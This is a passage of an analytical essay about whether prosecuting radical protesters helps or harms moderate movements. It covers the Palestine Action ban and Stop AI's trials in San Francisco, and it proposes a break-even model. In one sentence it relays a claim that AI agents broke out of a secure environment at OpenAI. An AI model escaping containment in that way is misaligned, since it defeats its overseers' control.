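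The ban also made it a crime to invite support for the group. People can still campaign for the Palestinians, demonstrate against Elbit or oppose the ban. Ball's *The government has lost the argument on Palestinian Action* explains that a sign reading "I oppose the proscription of Palestine Action" is legal, but one reading "I support Palestine Action" is not.

The campaign group Defend Our Juries asked people to break this rule openly by sitting in public with signs that read "I oppose genocide, I support Palestine Action". On 9 August 2025, police arrested 532 people in London's Parliament Square, according to Statewatch's *UK peaceful protesters treated as terrorists as politicians fuel far right activity*. The Independent reported that 1,630 of the 1,886 terrorism-related arrests in official figures for the year to September 2025 were for supporting Palestine Action. There were 248 terrorism-related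 arrests in the previous year. The average age of those arrested for supporting the group was 57, compared with 30 for the other suspects.

The arrests continued through 2026. Al-Monitor's *Fight over pro-Palestinian group ban heads to UK's highest court* (2026) reports that London police arrested more than 300 people on one Saturday shortly before a court hearing that November, and that Defend Our Juries put the total since the ban at about 4,200. The Supreme Court heard a lower figure of more than 3,000. Both totals count arrests, so they may include some people more than once.

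Many people were clearly willing to risk a terrorism conviction to oppose the ban. But the arrest figures have no baseline, because holding the same sign was legal until 5 July 2025. They don't measure how many people supported the group before the ban, or how many have since stopped saying so. Nor do they measure whether the ban achieved its main purpose of stopping attacks on factories and air bases. A ban could lead hundreds of retired people to protest with placards in Parliament Square and still deter the few who would break into an arms factory.

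### The court rulings

Huda Ammori, one of Palestine Action's founders, challenged the ban in court. In February 2026 the High Court ruled that it was unlawful because Cooper had not followed her own policy on banning groups and because the ban interfered disproportionately with free expression and assembly. The judges left the ban in place while the government appealed. London's police said they would stop arresting people for holding the signs but later started again. Amnesty International UK's *UK mass arrests of protesters opposing Palestine Action proscription* condemned the renewed arrests.

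In June the Court of Appeal reversed the ruling on both points. It held that the High Court had given too little weight to the home secretary's judgement about future risks, and that Palestine Action was not an ordinary civil disobedience group because its members hid from the police. It accepted that the ban would have a "chilling effect" on people who feared that lawful statements might be mistaken for support, but considered this justified. Prosecutors then prepared to go ahead with more than 700 cases against supporters, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Over 700 cases against Palestine Action supporters set to go ahead* (2026).

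The Supreme Court heard Ammori's appeal on 4 and 5 November and reserved judgment, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026). Ammori's barrister argued that only three of the group's 385 actions in five years met the definition of terrorism. The government replied that serious damage to property could be terrorism even if nobody meant to endanger life. Two Jewish community organisations told the court that activists had attacked Jewish charities and Jewish-owned businesses, while another Jewish group denied that Palestine Action had targeted Jews.

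Sixteen months after the ban, supporters were still deliberately risking arrest, and police detained 27 of them outside the Supreme Court on the first day of the hearing. Their persistence doesn't fit Martin's expectation that official channels dampen outrage. The High Court's ruling may even have encouraged supporters, since three judges had agreed that the ban was unlawful.

### What the public thought of the ban

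YouGov's *Britons split on the banning of Palestine Action* found that 20% of people had a favourable view of the group, 39% had an unfavourable view and 42% did not know. Opinion on the ban was more evenly divided, with 33% calling it right, 27% wrong and 39% unsure. The ban therefore had less support than the group's unpopularity might suggest.

However, only 11% of people with an unfavourable view of the group thought the ban was wrong, and they made up about 4% of the whole public. Most opponents of the ban either liked the group or had no opinion of it. This resembles the result of the Russian experiment, in which people mainly objected to the repression of protesters they already liked.

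The government faced more opposition within its own party. In August 2025, 71% of Labour members thought the ban was wrong and 21% thought it was right, according to LabourList's *Seven in ten Labour members believe Palestine Action ban is wrong* (2025). Among Labour voters in YouGov's survey, 41% called it wrong and fewer than about a quarter called it right. Both polls measured opinion after the ban, so they can't show how many people changed their view of the group because of it.

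Views of the conflict itself seem to have been stable. More in Common (2025), a research group that studies public opinion, found that the share of people siding with either Israel or the Palestinians changed little over two years. The ban may have had a small effect, but there is no sign of a large one.

### The Elbit raid and the June 2026 sentences

One of the incidents behind the ban came to trial while police were still arresting the sign-holders. In the early hours of 6 August 2024, Charlotte Head drove a van through the gates of an Elbit site in Bristol. She and three other activists broke equipment with sledgehammers and crowbars, hoping to stop production of drones they believed would kill people in Gaza. They caused £1.2 million of damage. During a confrontation with guards and police, Samuel Corner hit a police sergeant, Kate Evans, twice in the back with a sledgehammer and fractured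 her spine. Evans told the court almost two years later that she was still recovering and often woke in a panic.

The first jury acquitted six defendants of aggravated burglary and violent disorder but could not agree on criminal damage. At a retrial in May 2026, a second jury convicted four of criminal damage and acquitted the other two. Corner was also convicted of inflicting grievous bodily harm.

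On 12 June Justice Johnson sentenced Corner to seven years and eight months, Head and Leona Kamio to five years each, and Fatema Rajwani to four years and eight months. He found that the criminal damage had a "terrorist connection" because the four wanted to influence the government and intimidate a section of the public for a political cause. ABC News reported that, because of this finding, they must serve at least two-thirds of their sentences and need the Parole Board's approval to leave prison.

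Amnesty called it disproportionate to treat criminal damage as terrorism, and police arrested more than 100 protesters outside the court. Some people may accept a long sentence for Corner, who seriously injured someone, but think five years is too long for breaking machines. Others may think that anyone who joins a sledgehammer raid shares the blame for what happens. Pollsters do not appear to have asked about the four separately. The protest outside the court is poor evidence of new sympathy because similar protests had been taking place for almost a year.

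### Comparing the three crackdowns

In each country, the authorities targeted others besides the people who had blocked roads or broken machinery. Dutch police arrested activists for calling for a blockade, German authorities threatened donors in their notice, and British police arrested people for holding signs. Of the first 221 people arrested under the British ban, only one was suspected of belonging to Palestine Action, according to Counter Terrorism Policing. Such measures give outsiders a reason to object even if they don't like the radicals. For example, a trade unionist who thinks it foolish to sit on a motorway may still worry about the police arresting people for announcing a protest.

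The risks of joining in varied between the three countries. Dutch supporters could stand above the road, or sit on it and expect to be released within hours. In Britain, holding a cardboard sign was enough to risk arrest, and the director of public prosecutions warned that a terrorism conviction can restrict travel and bar people from some jobs. This may help explain why so many of those arrested were of retirement age. German supporters could march lawfully, but the website notice made giving money, the simplest form of help, look dangerous.

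All three groups belonged to much larger movements, so the comparison can't show whether a smaller movement would have responded the same way. Dutch environmental organisations were ready to act within a day. In a YouGov survey reported by Middle East Eye, 55% of people in Britain opposed Israel's actions in Gaza and 15% supported them. Hess and Martin think institutional repression can backfire only if such a movement exists.

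In Britain, thousands of people risked arrest to declare support for the group even though an activist had broken a police officer's back. By contrast, the Dutch prosecutors described near-accidents, and the German charges concerned blockades and property damage. The British supporters may have been thinking more about Gaza or free speech than about the raid, and the injury may have kept other people away.

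The clearest change was in participation. Dutch organisations joined a protest they had not planned to join, and British supporters repeatedly broke a new law. Funding may have changed in Germany. There is no good evidence that the crackdown in any of the three countries increased support for moderate organisations or for the policy the radicals wanted. The British ban was still in force when the Supreme Court heard the appeal.

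Comparing the weeks before and after a crackdown can't rule out other causes of a change. Extinction Rebellion's blockades were already growing, and the war in Gaza gave people new reasons to protest throughout 2025. The break-in at Brize Norton, two weeks before the ban took effect, also drew attention, so some people who heard of Palestine Action that summer would have supported it without the ban.

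Like the historical backfires, these cases are known partly because people rallied, but two Dutch court cases from January 2023 allow a small check on this selection effect. The four activists convicted on 13 January for preparing a blockade received 45 hours of community service, about as much as the sedition defendants received later. But the FNV and Greenpeace did not announce that they would join the protest until police had taken six people from their homes for calling for a blockade.

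## Prosecutions of AI protesters up to December 2026

The best-documented prosecutions of AI protesters took place in San Francisco, where the leading AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic are based. They involved far fewer people than the thousands of arrests over Palestine Action, and the best-known sentence was 14 days, compared with the years that British judges gave the M25 organisers.

### Stop AI and its more moderate neighbours

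Stop AI is a loosely organised group based across the bay from San Francisco. It wants a permanent international ban on AI development, which its members think will probably lead to human extinction. Sam Kirchner, a former electrical engineering technician, moved from Seattle to found the group in 2024, according to the public broadcaster KQED. It consisted mostly of a few people who had once lived together in a house in Oakland. From October 2024 they repeatedly blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices.

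Guido Reichstadter, its best-known activist, had protested for other causes before. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) reports that in 2022 he went on hunger strike for two weeks over climate change, then spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. In 2025 he went without food for 30 days outside Anthropic's headquarters. He wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to meet him and call for an end to AI development, but Amodei did not respond.

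PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI, keeps to lawful protest. Futurism reported that its members were among nearly 200 people who demonstrated outside Anthropic in March 2026. Stop the AI Race organised the protest to ask Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to commit publicly to a pause. ControlAI, another moderate group, briefs lawmakers.

These groups differ more in tactics than in demands. Connor Leahy, who runs ControlAI in the United States, wants governments to make it a crime to create superintelligence, AI that could outperform people at every task. Stop AI's demand is broader, but it is the movement's radical flank mainly because its members break the law.

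### The chained doors

On 22 February 2025 Reichstadter put a steel chain through the handles of OpenAI's front doors and locked it. He and other members of Stop AI then sat down in front of the doors, and OpenAI called the police. The officers told the protesters they were on private property but could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business after Chaining Doors* (2026). The protesters refused, so the police cited them and cut the chain.

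Kirchner had announced through a megaphone that OpenAI should not exist, but the blockade can't have disrupted much of the company's work, since it took place on a Saturday, when the offices were closed.

Prosecutors charged Kirchner, Reichstadter and Wynd Kaufmyn with trespassing and other misdemeanours, the less serious class of American crimes. Kaufmyn had taught at City College of San Francisco for about 40 years. All three admitted blocking the business and told KQED they were going to court to draw attention to their cause.

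### A subpoena, a lockdown and another arrest

In November 2025 a member of the defence team served Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a subpoena to testify at the trial while Altman was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. Reichstadter said Altman would have to testify that he was "consciously endangering the existence of humanity". The incident made national headlines, but the court quashed the subpoena in December.

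On 21 November Kirchner missed a court hearing, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. The same day, OpenAI locked down its offices because of threats that the authorities believed had come from him. The next day, Stop AI announced that Kirchner had assaulted another member. His remarks had made the group fear he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. The group added that its members still cared about him.

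Kirchner wrote on social media that he no longer belonged to Stop AI, and then disappeared. Nobody in the group had seen him by the time Kaufmyn's trial began the following year. Asked about him at a press conference, she turned to the livestream camera and pleaded with him to get in touch.

Stop AI had committed to nonviolence and publicly reported its co-founder within a day. This may have limited the damage to its reputation, but the disappearance of an allegedly violent member brought it more national attention than most of its protests had.

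On 4 December police arrested Reichstadter outside OpenAI's headquarters for allegedly breaching a court order to stay away. He had announced the day before that he would keep protesting there. His trial was due to start on 5 December, but he was in jail without bond that day and the court postponed it to late January. Like the Extinction Rebellion subscribers who had experienced repression, he was willing to take further risks after an arrest. But he had been taking risks for other causes since at least 2022, so the arrest probably did not create that willingness.

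### Wynd Kaufmyn's trial

Kaufmyn was the first member of Stop AI to stand trial in San Francisco. She faced four misdemeanour charges: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. The last charge sounds much worse than what prosecutors described, a group of people sitting in front of a locked door. In the Chinese experiment by Pan and colleagues, the name of the offence changed what people thought of a stranger. The charges may have affected opinion of Kaufmyn in the same way, since most people who read about the case would have known nothing else about her.

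A Stop AI activist who stood trial after blockading OpenAI's headquarters could have gone to jail for up to a year. She guessed that the judge would give her about 30 days, and said she was not worried and wanted to get the message out (Gazetteer SF, *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, 2026).

Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses an illegal act done to prevent a more serious harm. Kaufmyn believed there was a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. If that is right, padlocking an office door is a trivial wrong by comparison. But the defence usually also requires an emergency and no adequate lawful alternative. A prosecutor could point out that the police had offered the protesters an alternative a few feet away, and that chaining a closed office does little to prevent extinction.

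The defence called Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who has long warned about unchecked AI development. His testimony gave jurors a respected expert's view of the danger, and Kaufmyn said afterwards that this was why the result surprised her. It does not show that the judge allowed jurors to acquit on grounds of necessity.

The jury found her guilty on all four counts, and the San Francisco District Attorney announced the verdict on 9 June 2026. The jurors may have doubted Russell's warnings, or accepted them and still thought she had no right to chain the door. Hess and Martin's distinction between arguments over a movement's claims and over its methods applies to juries too.

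Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business. Mishaan said he did so because the charge raised problems under the First Amendment, which protects free speech and assembly. Begert sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail for the other three counts. She would serve seven, because each day in jail counted as two. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* adds that she could pay off her fines and fees with 128 hours of community service and had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan planned to challenge the stay-away order.

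Brooke Jenkins, the district attorney, said the verdict sent "a resounding message" that protesters could not endanger public safety as a means to an end. Her press release doesn't mention anyone being hurt or trapped, so the claim about public safety seems exaggerated. A better argument for the prosecution is that the police had let the group protest and asked it only to move to the pavement. The state was therefore punishing the group for using a chain and refusing to leave rather than for its opinion.

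Kaufmyn's defenders also simplify the case. In *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?*, the political scientist Markus Holdo (2026) writes that her crime was refusing to get up and leave when police broke up the blockade, but he does not mention that the group had chained and padlocked the doors. Readers who know only that a pensioner sat on the ground will find her 14-day sentence much harsher than readers who also know about the chained doors.

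Kaufmyn, by then 69, surrendered to the authorities on 14 August. She seems to have been the first person sentenced to jail for protesting against AI. News reports described her as apparently the first person jailed for it, but Reichstadter had already spent time in the same jail before trial.

### The Golden Gate Bridge defendants

Jenkins's office was prosecuting a much more serious protest case at the same time. On 15 April 2024 pro-Palestinian activists stopped their cars on the Golden Gate Bridge, linked their arms through pipes and blocked the southbound lanes. On 2 July 2026, less than a month after Kaufmyn's verdict was announced, Mission Local (2026) reported the verdicts on seven of them.

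| | Kaufmyn | The seven bridge defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Protest | Sat in front of the chained doors of a closed office | Blocked traffic for four hours |
| Most serious charge | Misdemeanour | Felony conspiracy |
| Maximum penalty before the verdict | One year in jail | 14 years in prison, or 15 for one defendant |
| Verdict | Guilty on four counts, one of which the judge dismissed | Guilty of several misdemeanours; no verdict on felony conspiracy or on trespass to interfere with a business |
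| Penalty | 14 days in jail | At most about five years each, as estimated before sentencing |

The difference in charges broadly follows the difference in harm, since blocking traffic on a major bridge for four hours affects far more people than a locked office on a Saturday. But earlier protests on the bridge, in 1989 and 2020, had not led to felony charges, and a defence lawyer called Jenkins, the district attorney, "overzealous". While Jenkins was still deciding what charges to bring, KQED's *Could protesters who shut down Golden Gate Bridge be charged* quoted a critic who feared a "chilling effect" on lawful protest. It also mentioned 78 people arrested for blocking the Bay Bridge, who were paying a very small amount of compensation to one person with a medical bill.

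Kaufmyn got off lightly by some comparisons, but she fared worse than some of the Golden Gate protesters. Jenkins had charged 26 people over that protest, 18 of them only with misdemeanours, and all 18 had their cases dismissed or diverted out of court. Kaufmyn also faced only misdemeanours but went to jail. One reason may be that she and the other Stop AI defendants wanted a public trial, which is riskier than a quiet settlement but brings publicity.

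Both juries heard a good deal about what the defendants were protesting. The bridge defendants' lawyers introduced evidence about the war in Gaza and argued that the protesters' message could not be separated from their intent. Both juries still convicted on most counts, whereas juries in Barkan's research were more willing to acquit antiwar defendants. The bridge jury was more divided, splitting ten to two for conviction on the felony and eleven to one for acquittal on trespass to interfere with a business.

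Supporters of the bridge defendants packed the courtroom, shouted "shame" at the jurors and chanted in the hall. Only about 20 people, mostly Stop AI members, came to Kaufmyn's press conference on the first day of her trial. The bridge defendants could draw support from the large pro-Palestinian movement, while Stop AI was a small group that many in its own movement did not join.

### What followed Kaufmyn's jailing

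The jail sentence's most visible effect was on news coverage. When the trial began, Stop AI emailed a press release, but only Gazetteer SF turned up. Kaufmyn blamed the short notice, because the court had not ordered her to appear until the previous Thursday. She also said many people were probably watching online.

Foreign media reported her jailing in August, including IBTimes UK in *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) and the Israeli site ynet in *הראשונה בעולם* ("the first in the world", 2026). The Guardian also covered it, and the opening of its report, reproduced in Note's *The first anti-AI protester to be jailed has a message*, explains that the group was protesting against the pursuit of superintelligence. Readers of these reports could therefore learn what she wanted, which was seldom true of the coverage of Just Stop Oil. This comparison rests on a handful of articles rather than a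 systematic count.

Kaufmyn also spoke from jail to the American news programme Democracy Now!. She warned that AI might kill everyone, but also blamed it for the killing of Palestinians, surveillance, fascism, lost jobs, suicides and mass shootings. Leahy then spoke for most of the segment, *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, explaining superintelligence and urging viewers to contact their lawmakers. The presenters did not ask him about Kaufmyn, and he did not mention her. His moderate group thus got airtime alongside coverage of a radical's punishment without having to approve or condemn her actions. The programme might have invited him anyway, since he also discussed a recent incident in which, he said, AI agents had broken out of a secure environment at OpenAI.

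Others concerned about AI or the right to protest openly supported her. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who campaigns on the dangers of AI, thought it farcical that she was in jail when AI executives who warned of extinction were not. In Khan (2026), *AI Safety Protester Jailed*, a human rights research organisation condemned her imprisonment and asked the authorities not to punish activists disproportionately. It reported that supporters were calling her the "Rosa Parks of AI Risk", after the black woman whose arrest for refusing to give up her bus seat set off the Montgomery bus boycott. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the safety nonprofit Evitable, had gone further at the start of the trial and urged people to take direct, nonviolent action immediately. Stop AI's press coordinator described Evitable as loosely affiliated with the group, so Krueger's support is weak evidence of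 how the movement's moderates reacted.

These statements show sympathy for the person punished, but they came from people already worried about AI or protest rights, so they can't show what the general public thought. Neither Khan nor Holdo cites a poll on the sentence, and Gazetteer SF gives no figures for donations or new members, which would be the simplest way to see whether the case helped Stop AI.

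Crowd sizes are a rough measure of participation. About 20 people attended a press conference when the trial began, and about 20 attended another when Stop AI announced the sentence. Each crowd was about a tenth the size of the one at the lawful protest outside Anthropic in March. Prosecution had not visibly enlarged the group by then. But both press conferences took place before Kaufmyn entered jail and before the international coverage, so these counts would not show a later rise.

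Any later rise would be hard to attribute to her case, because three other events could also have brought people into the movement. In the same month, Senator Bernie Sanders asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause AI development. More than 13,000 researchers and technology workers also called for countries to coordinate a slowdown. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned over the company's lack of accountability and won support from other developers.

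The sentence did not persuade Kaufmyn to stop, and she said she would keep organising even in jail. But the group was turning from AI companies towards City Hall, where she hoped to win over the city's supervisors, including the board's president, Rafael Mandelman, an old acquaintance. She said this change had begun before the stay-away order, because legislators were the ones who needed to stop the companies.

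More than three months after the jailing, the wider movement remained cautious, with little sign of a rush to follow Kaufmyn's example. On 2 December 2026 Elliot Callender, aged 22, was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, used the strike to point out the gap between how urgent AI safety advocates consider the danger and how willing they are to take drastic measures.

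### Arrests in Washington and at data centre meetings

Four days before Kaufmyn entered jail, more than 30 student activists occupied the lobby of a Washington building that housed an OpenAI lobbying office. They unfurled a banner reading "Stop Stealing Our Future" and stayed for two hours, until police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* that the climate group Sunrise Movement and the anti-AI organisation QuitGPT organised the protest. It was part of a month of actions in more than 20 states that urged politicians to "Dump Big Tech".

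One of the student organisers spoke about jobs, drinking water and the influence of technology companies on elections. These complaints could attract people who have never thought about superintelligence. The occupation therefore belongs to a broader backlash against AI companies, and a moderate organisation that lobbies about extinction might not regard the students as its radical flank. The students were arrested too early for the occupation to have been a response to Kaufmyn's time in jail, though her conviction and sentence were already public.

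Arrests over data centres, which house the computers that run AI, involve even less of an organised radical flank. Wilkins (2026), in *The Number of Regular People Being Arrested for Protesting Data Centers*, counted at least 37 arrests in the United States between January and early August 2026. In another 12 cases, police stepped in to keep protesters or speakers away from local officials. The count probably misses some incidents, because minor confrontations often don't reach the news.

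Those arrested included farmers, teachers and suburban parents. Pablo Payan, a 42-year-old maintenance manager, went to a public meeting in Hobart, Indiana, about a planned Amazon data centre. He refused to identify himself before speaking, and officers began to remove him. He says when he asked why, they arrested him for criminal trespass and disorderly conduct. Payan believed they wanted to intimidate others who might speak.

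An arrest like this is more likely to seem unjust than one for chaining a door, because moderates recommend speaking at public meetings. It may also frighten ordinary residents more, since they did not come prepared to be arrested. But the count of 37 arrests doesn't show how many ended in conviction, whether attendance at later meetings rose or fell, or what the neighbours thought.

### The firebomb and "anti-tech extremism"

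The most serious charges against an opponent of AI concern an attack on Sam Altman's home. Prosecutors say Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at the house shortly before 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026 and set an outer gate on fire. Less than an hour later, he allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt. Local News Matters reported that he was carrying an anti-AI manifesto, and according to the federal complaint, he had written about "our impending extinction".

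Jenkins charged him with two counts of attempted murder, attempted arson and other offences, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Federal prosecutors added charges of attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). The firearm was the firebomb, because the law cited in the U.S. Department of Justice complaint counts incendiary devices as firearms.

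His public defender called the case "clearly overcharged" and a property crime at best. She said he had been in an acute mental health crisis (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026). The state case was still at an early stage in July, when a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

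Federal authorities labelled the attack domestic terrorism, according to FOX LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home*. The label is understandable for an alleged attempt to kill an executive over his company's work, but it is much harder to justify calling other critics of AI extremists.

In May 2026 WIRED reported on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centres, where federal and local agencies share intelligence. An extract in Information for Practice's *US Law Enforcement Warns of ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Hatred Grows* describes a national effort to monitor a "worryingly broad" category of people and activities. According to Riethmüller's *Internal documents*, the authorities feared AI-related unrest and were watching movements critical of technology.

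In this way, suspicion of violent activists spills over onto lawful critics. A government has good reason to look for anyone planning another firebombing, but a farmer who objects to a data centre shares only a dislike of the AI industry with Moreno-Gama. Wilkins makes much the same point about the people arrested at public meetings. If officials treat lawful critics and violent activists as one group, the lawful critics may become more cautious about joining a group or speaking in public, even if nobody charges them.

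The firebombing also came two months before Kaufmyn's conviction, in the same city, and targeted the head of OpenAI, the company she had protested against. Stop AI had spent the previous winter answering questions about Kirchner. San Franciscans who read only the headlines would have seen a threatened attack on OpenAI, then an actual one, and then the conviction of a woman for refusing to leave a "riot" at its doors.

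## Could prosecution turn a negative flank effect positive for AI safety?

A prosecution can turn a negative flank effect positive only if the radicals were already harming the moderates. Nobody seems to have measured whether they are in AI safety. No experiment or poll from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured what people think of Stop AI or PauseAI, or whether reading about one group changes their opinion of the other.

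### The nearest evidence

Researchers have tested messages about AI rather than the groups that spread them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public, partly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to connect the danger to their own lives. The paper's message tests had 1,063 respondents. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization*, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

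A British trial found much the same. In March 2026 Social Change Lab had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. The forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that human extinction scored 14 out of 100, the lowest of all the harms. These results suggest that Stop AI has chosen a message that makes it hard to win support, but PauseAI warns of extinction too. They don't show that the radicals' conduct reduces support for the moderates.

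There is better evidence that reporters and commentators associate the groups with each other and with violent people. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that Daniel Moreno-Gama, the suspect in the firebombing of Sam Altman's home, had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. He had also asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when the answer was a firm yes. Both groups said he had never been a member. Fortune (2026) reports that some commentators blamed Stop AI anyway. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, was travelling to Washington for a lawful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and ended up answering questions about him. She said she felt "really smeared".

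PauseAI lost time and perhaps some goodwill among journalists as a result. It is unknown whether the group also lost public support, and the contrast with a man accused of attempted murder might have made PauseAI, which lobbies Congress, look more reasonable.

An experiment could test this cheaply. In its funding proposal *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the think tank Social Change Lab asked for at least $25,000 to test messages on about 1,500 people. By the usual planning rules, that sample would be just about large enough to detect a flank effect as big as the one Simpson and colleagues found.

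### The debate within AI safety

Without such evidence, people in AI safety argue mainly from other movements and from their own experience. Some, including the researcher and writer Anton Leicht, fear that activism will discredit the field. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes him as writing that seeking popular support "exposes reasonable AI safety organisations to association with perceived crackpot protesters". Leicht also expects a mass movement to push for crude or unworkable policies. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, worries that in an alliance with broader anti-AI groups, passionate people who understand the subject poorly would overwhelm the alliance.

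Elmore accepts protest but rejects lawbreaking. Stop AI's founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, had been involved in PauseAI and wanted to use civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," she told Goldman. PauseAI forbids illegal acts, vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messages so that the public will not associate it with extreme views.

The case for a radical flank is partly that it draws attention to an issue. Cathy Rogers, a research consultant with Social Change Lab, told Transformer that a flank can raise an issue's profile so that "all boats rise". Her example is Insulate Britain, whose roadblocks were unpopular. In her account, they made home insulation a much more prominent issue, and moderate groups working on it then made progress and won changes in policy. Rising energy bills could also explain some of that. Rogers does not predict that a flank will help AI safety,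 and she warns that violence can tarnish a whole movement.

Another argument is that a company or government facing both lobbyists and people chaining doors may settle with the lobbyists, much as Haines thought white donors had done in the 1960s. This works only if the radicals are troublesome enough to be worth avoiding, and a few people outside a closed office probably aren't.

Some activists favour confrontation because they think milder protest is useless. A short PauseAI protest frustrated Michael Trazzi, so he went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices for a week. He thinks companies respond only to people who come every day and are "actually being annoying". His protest was legal, but Wynd Kaufmyn went further and was willing to go to jail to be heard. Before her trial, she told Gazetteer SF that she was "willing to accept the consequences".

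Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, defends its approach for another reason, which is that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". She thought this had become more important after the firebombing, although some members were anxious about their group's association with the attack. If she is right, a radical flank could protect moderates by keeping desperate people from doing something worse. This is hard to check because there is no record of attacks that were prevented this way.

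### A break-even condition

Suppose a radical act has reduced support for moderate groups. Whether news of the punishment can more than make up for this depends on five quantities:

- *d* is the average fall in support for moderates among people who heard of the act.
- *a* is the share of those people who go on to hear of the punishment.
- *q* is the share of the people hearing of the punishment who find it unjust.
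- *b* is the average gain in support for moderates among those who find it unjust.
- *s* is the average loss in support for moderates among everyone else who hears of it.

There is a loss *s* because a trial reminds people of the act and may confirm their low opinion of the activists. The overall effect turns positive only if:

*a*[*qb* − (1 − *q*)*s*] > *d*

The part in square brackets is the average change in support among people who hear of the punishment. Multiplying it by *a* gives the average change among everyone who heard of the act, including those who never learned of the punishment. The inequality is only an aid to reasoning. It doesn't come from a study, and nobody has measured these quantities for AI.

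An example with invented figures shows how demanding this condition is. Suppose support runs from 0 to 100, with *d* = 2, *b* = 5 and *s* = 2. If everyone who heard of the act also hears of the punishment, then 5*q* − 2(1 − *q*) must be greater than 2, so more than 57% of them must find the punishment unjust. If only half hear of it, the average gain among them must be twice as large, which raises the required share to 86%. If fewer than 40% hear of it, the effect cannot turn positive even if all of them find it unjust.

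A punishment can also reduce the harm without reversing it. With the same figures, if everyone hears of the sentence and 40% find it unjust, the moderates' loss shrinks from 2 points to 1.2. But if fewer than about 29% find it unjust, the punishment adds to the harm, and wider coverage increases it further.

*b* is the quantity most likely to disappoint activists, because it measures support for moderates, not sympathy for the prisoner. The nurse in the runway example thought the organiser's sentence was far too long, but her opinion of the residents' association stayed the same. If everyone reacted as she did, *b* would be zero however much sympathy people felt for the prisoner. The Russian and British evidence also suggests that people who object to a punishment mostly liked the protesters already. Many of them probably support the moderates too, so the moderates may have little support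 left to gain from them.

### Severity and nonviolence

Kaufmyn's two-week sentence was too short to shock many people. Few people in the German donation experiment objected to eight months, and most people in one British poll accepted much longer terms. Her sentence may look harsher beside others in the same city. Scripps News' *Felony charges dropped against Golden Gate Bridge protesters* (2026) reports that the seven bridge defendants received 30 days and a $1,000 fine. Their 30 days were only about twice as long as her sentence, for a far more disruptive protest.

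Some people may object to any jail time for Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old who hurt nobody, but pollsters do not appear to have asked Americans about the case.

The public's reaction also depends heavily on how people picture what she did. YouGov's *Survey* (2026) of attitudes to protest asked 1,140 Americans which methods were acceptable. About 67% said sit-ins were always or usually acceptable, but only 18% said so of protesters locking themselves to structures and 12% of blocking traffic. The survey concerned protest in general, and Kaufmyn's group locked a door rather than themselves. Still, Stop AI's protest combined a method most Americans accept with one similar to a method few accept, so her supporters have reason to emphasize the sit-in and the district attorney has reason to emphasize the chain.

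Threats and attacks are far less acceptable. Only 5% of those surveyed accepted threats of physical violence against political figures, and 6% accepted defacing property. If a protester goes to prison for either, the share of people who find the punishment unjust will probably be well below the 29% in the invented example.

### News reach and a movement able to respond

Newspapers in several countries covered Kaufmyn's jailing, but that doesn't show that many people remember it. Many people miss even much bigger AI news. Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) reports that 31% of 2,000 adults surveyed less than two weeks after the attack on Altman's home said they were not familiar with him. Probably only a small minority could name Kaufmyn, who had blocked his company's doors.

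The original blockade attracted even less attention, so most people who heard of her jailing probably learned about the act and the punishment together. The break-even condition covers only people who already knew of the act. For everyone else, there was no earlier harm to reverse, so the effect depends on whether the whole story makes them like moderate groups more or less. This makes a benefit easier to achieve, but people could also first hear of AI safety through coverage of a criminal conviction.

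Coverage lasts longer if a movement keeps drawing attention to a case, and Hess and Martin's fifth hypothesis is that institutional repression will not backfire without such a movement. The organised movement against AI is still small. Britain's biggest AI protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people at its peak according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, and 500 over the whole day according to the organisers. The laetrile campaign, by comparison, grew to 30,000 members.

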